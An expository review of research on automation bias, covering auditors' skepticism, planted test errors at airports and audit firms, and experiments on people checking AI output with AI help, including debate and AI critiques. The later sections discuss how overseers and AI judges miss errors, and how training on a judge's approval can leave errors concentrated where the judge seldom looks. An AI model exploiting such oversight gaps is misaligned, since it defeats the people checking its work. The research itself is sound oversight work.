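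In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tried to combine explanations with forcing by testing partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the person to work out. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the maze studies, since a complete solution can be easier to check. De Jong adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that participants engaged with the forcing task when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore be least useful to reviewers who don't know how to check the answer, even though they need the most help.

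### Wording, nudges and motivation in audits

Auditing researchers have mostly tried to change the auditor's frame of mind rather than how a tool presents its answers. Nolder, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2022), in *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task*, changed only the wording of a firm's instructions. They gave 58 experienced auditors from three of the four largest firms a case about an accounting estimate at a German electronics manufacturer. To counter a box-ticking mindset, they gave half the auditors instructions with skeptical words such as "open", "alert" and "unbiased". The other half got the more usual "test", "review" and "determine".

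Auditors who read the skeptical words came up with more valid arguments for and against management's estimate. They were also better at judging whether it was reasonable, and they agreed with each other more. The extra arguments in management's favor suggest that these auditors were thinking harder about the estimate, not simply distrusting it more. A second case with a sound estimate would have tested this directly.

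The wording made no significant difference to how much further testing the auditors recommended. This is surprising, because the wording kept their concern about the estimate high, and in both groups the amount of testing they recommended depended mainly on that concern. With about 29 auditors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate effect on testing. Alternatively, the wording may have made the auditors' judgment more skeptical without changing how they acted on it. In that case, it would be of little use to auditors like those who inherited charts from a colleague, noticed the red flag and did nothing about it.

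*Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* reports tests of two short messages, both on junior auditors with at most a year's experience. One message appealed to a social norm by telling auditors that people their age do well on audits because they pay attention to detail and notice aggressive accounting, which makes a company look better than the rules allow. The other called for justification by telling them that regulators had sanctioned some auditors for missing such accounting, and asking them to imagine answering personally for their opinion.

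In an online experiment, 100 auditors in France reviewed 14 pieces of evidence about a company and rated how aggressive its accounting was. The average rating was 6.4 out of 10 without a message and 7.2 with both messages. Neither message had a significant effect by itself. Since there was no correct rating, the higher rating may mean only that the auditors had become more suspicious.

The researchers then had 20 auditors in Canada try to pick out the three aggressive items among 14 for each company while a device tracked their eyes. The auditors found an average of 0.93 without a message and 1.4 with one. With a message, they also looked at these items sooner and returned to them more often. But every auditor did the task without a message first, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

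The researchers also counted only the aggressive items that auditors found, not the harmless ones they picked by mistake. Picking about 4.3 items at random would turn up 0.93 aggressive ones on average, and picking about 6.5 would turn up 1.4. About two more guesses per company would therefore be enough to produce the whole improvement. The eye tracking can't rule this out, because it combined attention to aggressive and harmless items. The messages clearly got auditors to look harder, but it is less clear that the auditors got better at telling aggressive items from harmless ones.

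Prompts about intrinsic motivation, a person's interest in the work itself, are meant for auditors who have stopped caring about the work. In research Kadous and Zhou published in 2019, auditors with that interest in mind considered more of the relevant evidence. Considering more evidence is a better sign than a higher risk rating, because it should also help an auditor recognize a sound estimate. The ranking exercise that Holmstrom and Peters plan to test is cheap enough for a firm to try, but it would not help a motivated auditor who lacks the skill to check the work.

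### Who took part, and whether the effects last

Few of these measures have been tested on the people and tools that an audit firm would want to know about.

| Measure | Did the test involve AI or an automated tool? | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or waiting for or requesting the AI's answer | Yes | Mostly online volunteers |
| Questions about an AI's plan | Yes | Online volunteers |
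| Explanations of an AI's answer | Yes | Mostly online volunteers |
| Skeptical wording | No | Experienced auditors |
| Social-norm and justification messages | No | Junior auditors |
| Prompts about interest in the work | No | Auditors |
| Counterarguing mindset | Yes | Auditors |
| Writing about one's own strengths | Yes, used by a specialist | Experienced auditors |

The last two rows come closest to conditions in an audit firm, but the counterarguing mindset makes auditors doubt a tool's work more, while writing about their own strengths makes them doubt AI-based advice less. A firm would need to know whether its auditors doubted AI too little or too much before choosing a safeguard. The prompts to think about a dishonest manager's strategy came from experiments without an AI tool and were meant to change where auditors look.

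None of these experiments shows that an effect lasts. Saiewitz and colleagues left a week between the questionnaire and the audit cases, but they didn't follow participants' behavior over time. Buçinca's participants answered about a dozen questions with each design. According to de Jong, researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions, and people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, much as they dismiss a familiar computer warning. A reviewer who has to name an assumption behind every AI draft could soon start giving a stock answer.

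De Jong also suggests that people who reflect only when the software prompts them may lose the habit of doing it unprompted. Nobody has tested this over months of work. A more immediate obstacle is that firms often buy AI tools to save time, and measures that slow people down are hard to defend when managers count finished files. A link to the right clause in a contract is easier to defend because it also saves the reviewer time.

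## Safeguards built on testing, incentives and supervision

Prompts, explanations and links change how a person handles a single review. An audit firm can also change the conditions that person works in. It can plant known errors to see who finds them, train people on a tool's failures, test the tool before releasing it, and decide what to praise its staff for. Firms and regulators already rely on some of these measures, although there is little evidence that they keep reviewers alert, and much of the evidence on planted errors comes from airports.

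### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers who X-ray luggage almost never see a bomb, so the prevalence effect makes them more likely to miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Officers who suspect something press a button and learn at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, they check the X-ray again without it, in case the bag also contains a real weapon.

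The system records every hit and miss. In the European Union, officers whose hit rate falls below a threshold need extra training, and some airports reward or penalize officers according to their scores.

Such a score is useful only if it predicts how well someone finds real weapons. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from one European airport, covering almost 1.2 million fictional items and 728 officers. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the officers. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise the average detection rate of 79% to about 85%.

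But officers found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so the scores overstated their performance. Their average hit rate on fictional items rose over the four years to around 90%. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. A firm that plants errors can still use the results to compare reviewers, but reviewers who find 90% of the planted errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

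It also takes many planted errors to measure one person. Statisticians call a score's reliability the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences and not luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional items gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the items were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

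*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula fitted the airport's data well. Starting from 0.7 at 100 items, it gives these values:

| Planted items per person | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.90 |

The airport added fictional items to 2.9% of bags, so an officer had to look at about 3,450 bags to see 100 fictional items. At that rate, an audit manager who reviews 300 workpapers a year would see about nine planted errors. If managers differ about as much as these officers did, nine errors would give a reliability of about 0.17, and a ranking of the managers would mostly reflect luck. A firm could still pool the results to learn how many errors a whole office misses, or whether reviewers miss more after the firm introduces a new tool.

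### Planted errors teach people what to look for

Planted errors might also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this in four experiments in which students searched for a letter T among Ls. In the first experiment, only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterward, students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. They hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there, with or without the extra displays, so they had not simply become more willing to answer "yes".

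In later experiments, students searched for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more the students improved at finding it. In one experiment, one letter was planted four times as often as the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. In another experiment, students who saw only one letter among the planted targets got no better at finding the other.

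Eye tracking suggests the reason is that the planted targets mainly changed where students looked. Students looked at about as many items before giving up with planted targets as without them (16.8 and 16.5 of the 24 on the screen), but with planted targets they looked first at items that resembled the commonly planted letter. In the other experiments, students took slightly longer to decide that a display had no target when targets had been planted in the task, so they may also have searched a little more thoroughly.

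An audit firm could easily plant the wrong kinds of errors. Suppose it plants wrong end dates in the output of its lease software because they are easy to make. Reviewers learn to check end dates, and their scores rise. If the software tends instead to leave out whole leases, reviewers may be no better at catching that, but the firm would be reassured by their rising scores. To test for omissions, the firm would have to delete true facts from a summary and see whether reviewers notice. It could base its planted errors on failures it has already seen, but reviewers would still get no practice with the kinds it hasn't discovered.

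The students' improvement may also be larger than a firm could expect. In the first experiment, the planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airports plant items in a few percent of bags. Becker and colleagues do cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't.

Unrealistic images are a more obvious weakness. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the system's images. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an unlikely place to hide one. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of bags.

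These flaws seem to have only a small effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other officers searched the same images. They found a weapon more easily when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but not when it seemed to pass through another object. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, officers at that airport would miss 12.8% of the fictional items instead of 11.7%. This difference is small compared with the gap between fictional and real items at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Part of that gap may exist because the software places items at random, while a person carrying out a covert test can hide them.

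Buser and colleagues argue that airports still need covert tests. Officers who press the button and learn that there was no fictional item may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A reviewer who raises a concern and learns that it wasn't one of the planted errors could make the same mistake. An audit firm would also have to remove the errors it planted. An airport can remove a fictional item by showing the bag a second time, but the firm would need a list of every planted error and someone to correct the file before a partner relied on it.

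### Training on a tool's failures

Planted errors show people that a tool can fail, and a firm could also show them this in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

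Participants who had experienced missed alarms monitored the alarms more closely afterward and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and they were no less likely to accept a wrong one. With so few participants, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect on commission errors. Still, the letter searches showed a similar pattern, with people getting better at catching the kind of failure they had experienced. A firm that wants its auditors to catch both missing leases and wrong dates should probably train them on both kinds of error.

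Telling people about automation bias looks less promising. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. This fits the process-control result if training reduces some errors without eliminating the bias. The memory of a failure may also fade quickly, since the programmers seemed to relax after a single correct answer from their coding agent. Planted errors have the advantage of repeatedly reminding people that the tool can fail.

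### Answering for the result

Another approach is to make people answer for their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some volunteers in a flight simulation that they would have to explain their performance. Those who had to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

Accountability could also have the opposite effect if people choose the answer their audience will accept, as Swinney's bank auditors may have done. In the flight simulation, the audience wanted accurate decisions, and the volunteers could check the gauges. An auditor, however, may answer to a partner who also cares about the budget and the client. Accountability should therefore help most when supervisors reward careful checking, which experiments suggest they often fail to do.

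### When the extra work finds nothing

The outcome effect is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier experiment on this effect with 89 audit seniors who had experience evaluating junior staff.

The seniors read about a junior auditor who noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and floor space had shrunk by about 20%. The junior asked questions, ran extra tests and went well over budget. The division turned out to have moved some of its operations overseas. The junior had the same reason to investigate in both versions of the case, but in one the accounts were correct, and in the other the overseas operation was recording revenue too early.

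The researchers also tried a remedy by showing half the seniors a note in the budget file that explained the warning sign, cited the auditing standards and described the extra tests. The seniors then rated the junior's performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations).

| | No note in the budget file | Note in the budget file |
|---|---|---|
| Junior found no misstatement | 1.63 | 1.67 |
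| Junior found a misstatement | 3.17 | 3.35 |

The note made almost no difference. Seniors who read it were somewhat more likely to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit, but they didn't give the junior a better rating. In the earlier experiment, having the junior consult the supervisor along the way had also failed, as had giving the team stronger support from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. Brazel and colleagues write that they replicated the effect in three studies without being able to reduce it, although they describe only one new experiment.

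They say that supervisors "penalize" skepticism that finds nothing, but the average rating for it, about 1.65, was still above expectations. The junior got less credit than when the skepticism uncovered a problem in the accounts. Some of that difference may be fair, because finding revenue that a company recorded too early takes skill as well as suspicion.

Whether this discourages skepticism depends on how the seniors would have rated a junior who ignored the warning sign and stayed within budget, which the experiment didn't test. If investigating such a sign reveals a misstatement 16% of the time, a junior who always investigates would get an average rating of about 1.9 (0.16 × 3.26 + 0.84 × 1.65). If a junior who ignores the sign gets 2.5, investigating earns a higher average rating only if it finds a misstatement more than half the time. If ignoring the sign gets a 1, investigating earns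 a higher rating even when it finds nothing. Brazel and colleagues suggest studying the decision not to investigate.

AI tools could make the outcome effect worse. An auditor who checks a good tool's answer against the contract will usually find that the tool was right. A supervisor who judges by results will think that time was wasted, and will think so more often as tools improve. Consistently rewarding appropriate skepticism is a more promising remedy than explaining the overrun, because such rewards did reduce the effect of false alarms on auditors. Planted errors could also help, because they guarantee that careful checking sometimes finds something. A supervisor then has successes to praise even in a year when the tool itself makes few mistakes.

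### What the British regulator recommends

The UK's FRC issued guidance in March 2026 for the central teams that build generative and agentic AI tools at audit firms. It advises firms to combine good design, certification, staff training and human review. Certification means testing whether a tool works well enough for a particular use before audit teams rely on it. The firm looks at the tool's design and instructions, then tests its output, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses. The firm may repeat the process when the underlying model changes or problems appear.

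Under the guidance, a firm can review a tool's output less extensively if the tool has done well in tests, and can tolerate more errors if people will check the output carefully. In the board-minutes example, the tool doesn't have to be perfect, partly because the auditor still reads the minutes.

The FRC's second example involves much less checking. An AI tool reads a company's sales contracts and gives each one a risk score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores individually, so the firm relies heavily on how well the tool did in certification. The firm tells auditors to watch for signs that the tool has sorted contracts wrongly, but they mostly see the contracts it selected.

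A firm can sensibly trade the quality of the tool against the quality of the review, but it has to know both. Suppose a tool leaves out 5% of the important facts, and the firm accepts this because it expects reviewers to notice 80% of the omissions. The firm would then lose 1% of the important facts. If reviewers notice just 20% of the omissions, it would lose 4%. The certification tests that the FRC describes measure the tool's output. A firm could measure its reviewers by planting omissions during a trial and counting how many they notice.

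The FRC also advises firms to train staff in ways to avoid automation bias. Given the evidence on training, a firm should be cautious about accepting a weaker tool because its staff have taken such a course. In its guidance, the FRC does list the risk that reviewers may not reliably spot errors as one reason for a firm to control more tightly how its staff use a tool.

This advice is based on professional judgment. A careful firm would follow it, and doing so may well reduce errors, but firms have collected little evidence of their own. A 2025 FRC review of how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools found that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality.

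### Invented references in a government report

Reviewers can miss even errors that are easy to check. In 2025, the Australian arm of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, delivered a report on welfare compliance to a government department for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems after the department published it. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model.

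This was consulting work, not an audit, and one case can't show how often such errors get through. Anyone can discover an invented reference by looking it up, as an outsider did here. An omission leaves nothing to look up, so publicly known cases probably overrepresent inventions relative to omissions.

### Why EY's inspection results improved

Each year, the PCAOB examines parts of selected audits and counts those in which the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. *2025 Inspection: Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) lists 3 such audits out of 64 at EY, another of the four largest firms, compared with 18 of 64 the year before. EY told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that the improvement was the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI.

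| Inspection year | EY | All four largest firms | The other three, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 26% | 19% |
| 2023 | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| 2024 | 28% | 20% | 17% |
| 2025 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The last column assumes that inspectors examined about the same number of audits at each firm.

The fall from 18 audits to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Generative AI isn't the explanation either, because EY began introducing generative and agentic tools in 2026 and the inspectors had mostly looked at audits of 2024 accounts. Any contribution from AI must have come from older kinds, such as software that searches for unusual transactions.

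EY made many other changes too. It dropped dozens of audit clients and set up central support teams, according to The Wall Street Journal (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* describes a multiyear effort to standardize the firm's work. EY also removed unnecessary steps from its audits and spent more on training and pay.

A firm can lower its deficiency rate by dropping clients, even if its auditing doesn't improve. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, and 80% of audits are deficient among the 20 most difficult clients and 15% among the other 80. The overall rate is 28%, but it falls to 15% if the firm drops the 20 difficult clients. The difficulty of EY's former clients isn't public, so dropping clients might explain much of the improvement or very little of it.

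The other three firms also improved, from about 17% to 9%. If EY had improved only as much as they did, its rate would have fallen by 8 points instead of 23. The remaining 15 points don't measure the effect of AI, because the other firms were using such tools too and EY had more room to improve, having started with the worst record.

The regulator may also have changed. An opinion piece, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), points out that the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the PCAOB dated its report on EY two months later than its reports on Deloitte and KPMG. The piece suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove some findings, but concedes that this is speculation. If the earlier trend had continued, the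 four firms' combined rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%, but it fell to 8%.

The PCAOB warns against reading too much into these figures. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the sample does not represent all of a firm's work, and the mix changes from year to year. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The published rates also don't show whether an auditor who used a tool noticed its mistakes, which a firm would need to know to judge skepticism.

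Later inspections may be even harder to interpret. EY now uses AI to review the quality and consistency of its audit documentation. Inspectors depend heavily on that documentation, so clearer files could lead to fewer findings even if the auditors question the evidence no more than before.

A firm could get a better answer from its own trials. The FRC notes that firms may release a tool to a few teams before certifying it fully, and that these teams often carry out the conventional procedure in full alongside the new one. If the firm chose the teams at random and planted the same errors in the files of teams with and without the tool, it could count how many each group missed. The teams with the tool should not see the conventional results while reviewing its output, because those results would reveal the mistakes they are supposed to find.

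## People using AI to check AI

AI researchers have run trials much like the one an audit firm could run on its own tools. They compare how well people check an AI system's output with and without AI help, on items with known answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind call the aim of this work amplified oversight, a name for scalable oversight that stresses making people better judges.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

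Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online participants judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. More careful raters had already determined the correct answers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that gave that verdict.

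The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a majority vote of participants on 80.6%, and the average participant on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

The researchers then tested whether AI help made people better at the hard sentences. They showed different parts of the AI's output to nine groups of about 70 people, while a tenth group worked alone. The table compares some of the nine groups with the tenth.

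| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear difference (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
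| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People followed wrong verdicts most when they also saw the AI's reasoning, even though they saw warnings in several places on the screen that the material could mislead. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the risk that a person who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

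Seeing the full argument raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on almost 40% of these sentences, so a 22-point fall in accuracy when it was wrong would cancel out that gain, and Jain and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was wrong only 12% of the time. If the same two effects held there, the full argument would raise accuracy by about 10 points. A company that tested its assistant on ordinary cases could therefore choose the wrong design for the hard cases it sends to people.

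Quotations without a verdict were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the hard sentences. They reduce searching but leave people to draw the conclusion, like a link that opens a contract at the right clause. In a follow-up, a majority vote of people with this help was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice. The researchers compared these people with the unaided participants from the first round, but people who had already taken part could join the follow-up. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided people. In that round, showing people the quotations made no significant difference, and showing them the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate.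 Jain and colleagues also slightly inflated the result by choosing the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured it.

### Critiques written by AI

OpenAI had earlier tried giving people critiques, short notes on what is wrong with a piece of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Other workers had written some of the summaries to include a subtle flaw. People who saw eight AI critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The critiques didn't just make people complain more, since about the same share of criticisms was valid in both groups.

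Most of the AI's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out, which is encouraging because reviewers easily miss omissions. But the instructions told people to read only as much of the original as they needed, which must have made omissions especially hard to find unaided. People who used an AI critique edited it only 15.3% of the time. The models were also better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, so a model's critique may leave out a flaw that the model could in some sense detect.

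McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, though these contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a program.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They improved its reviews mainly by removing false or trivial complaints. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they caught little that CriticGPT had missed, though there may have been little left to catch.

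### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In early tests, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a story, but debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. With the single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

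The adviser argued for the false answer about half the time, because the researchers assigned its side at random. From the paper's figures, judges ended up right 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If it argued for the truth with probability *q*, judges would be right with probability

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

This exceeds debate's 70.1% once *q* is above about 0.7. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when the adviser has a reason to mislead. With an adviser known to be right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time, which is better than with debate but worse than the 90% they would get by copying the adviser.

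Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant but smaller than it sounds, because people started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. The researchers had deliberately included many people who started with a false belief. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. A vote among several judges was more accurate, at 62.5%.

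A one-round debate did not help DeepMind's fact-checkers, perhaps because it gave them twice as much text as any other kind of assistance. Debate made them less likely to follow verdicts, whether right or wrong.

### Code reviewers who start from an AI's review

None of these experiments recorded where people looked. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) came closer to doing so. In that study, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with planted problems, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of base 16. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every planted problem and that the developers believed an AI had written.

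| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems that the automated reviews raised, and mostly commented on lines those reviews had picked out. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the final reviews reported 50%. If developers kept all of GPT-4's correct findings, then for every 100 planted problems they found about 8 of the 58 it had missed, a conditional detection rate of 14%. This figure is rough because it combines an average with a median, and because GPT-4 may have missed the harder problems.

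The developers took at least as long with an automated review as without one, partly because they had to check its comments. Their attention seems to have narrowed, though they may have read lines they didn't comment on. With only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment can't rule out that GPT-4's review halved or doubled the odds of reporting a planted problem.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes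 a larger industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes. In that study, developers acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the changes took longer to complete on average.

### The argument from auditing

The case for applying the auditing research to AI oversight has two premises and a conclusion:

- Auditors who use a tool search less under conditions that researchers can identify.
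- People who oversee AI work under those conditions.
- Their detection of errors will therefore fall in the same way, unless safeguards prevent it.

Most of the experiments give no direct evidence that auditors search less, because they recorded auditors' judgments and not their searches. The best evidence comes from two studies. Li and colleagues found that auditors opened the raw figures less often when they were given finished charts, and Ricchiute found that auditors turned first to reassuring evidence when they were given many short summaries. In the studies of discounted warnings, auditors had the evidence but gave it too little weight, which is a different problem from searching less.

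It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people tend to look less for problems in items a tool has already settled or passed over, particularly when disagreeing takes extra work. The code reviewers fit this description, although they spent no less time overall.

### Conditions that overseers share with auditors

Like auditors, people who oversee AI are usually given a finished answer that takes more work to reject than to accept. They may also have very little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure borderline cases were graded fairly.

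An overseer of AI also usually has no client who wants a clean result and no partner who has to keep the client, pressures that seem to have caused some of the auditors' failures. People may treat work differently when they know a machine produced it. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), programmers reviewed short files in which some sections were labeled as AI-written. The label made reviewers take longer but not look more critically.

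Errors were also more common in most of the experiments than they would be in much ordinary work, so the experiments may understate the share of errors that overseers miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on overseers consists mostly of theory and controlled studies with artificial tasks. Researchers know little about how people oversee AI in their ordinary jobs, so the premise that these overseers share auditors' conditions is plausible but largely untested.

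### Which errors people stop finding

With AI critiques, people found more planted flaws in summaries and wrote more comprehensive reviews of code. The code reviewers found as many planted problems with GPT-4's help as without it. The conclusion that detection will fall is therefore wrong if "detection" means the total number of errors found.

The conclusion is more plausible for errors that the assistant misjudges or misses. When the AI's verdict on a sentence was wrong, DeepMind's fact-checkers were less accurate than an unaided group if they saw both the verdict and the AI's reasoning. Both groups judged the same sentences, so harder sentences can't explain the difference. But people who saw only quotations were no less accurate than the unaided group, so the drop depends on the kind of help. "Unless safeguards prevent it" is therefore an important part of the argument, and here the safeguard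 was to withhold the verdict.

### An assistant with the same blind spots

An auditor's software doesn't normally prepare the accounts it checks. In AI oversight, the assistant may be a copy of the model that did the work, as it was for some of the summaries in the study by Saunders and colleagues. If the model made a mistake about the original story, a copy may make the same mistake.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and that either of two AI assistants approves 95% of the right ones. One assistant, whose weaknesses are independent of the model's, also approves 20% of the wrong answers, while the other, a copy of the model, approves 60% of them. The person checking sees the same approval from either assistant, but an approved answer has a 2.3% chance of being wrong with the independent assistant and a 6.6% chance with the copy.

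Using different models should help. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a question after a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, an outvoted judge gave in 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers had instructed these judges to start with true or false beliefs and had also given the mixed panels different personalities, so the choice of models may not fully explain the results.

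An independent assistant can still pass on mistakes from its sources. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested AI models that look for security flaws in code with the help of notes from an analysis program. When the notes wrongly listed a necessary safety check as present, the share of real flaws detected fell by up to 19 percentage points in several models. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

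False reassurance is dangerous for human auditors too, because it gives them nothing to look for. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step raised its accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points, but a second model improved less, and its improvement could be due to chance. A person who receives a clean report from an assistant misled by false reassurance may think that two systems checked the code, when only one did and it got the answer wrong.

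### Errors that survive training

A dishonest manager hides fraud where auditors rarely look. An AI system trained on a judge's approval can end up with well-hidden errors even without any intent to deceive, because training removes only the errors that the judge notices.

Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and its judge catches 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or half overall. If training eliminates each kind of error at the rate the judge catches it, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The judge, looking just as hard, now catches only 32% of them. An observer could easily mistake this drop for complacency, but urging the judge to be more skeptical would not help much.

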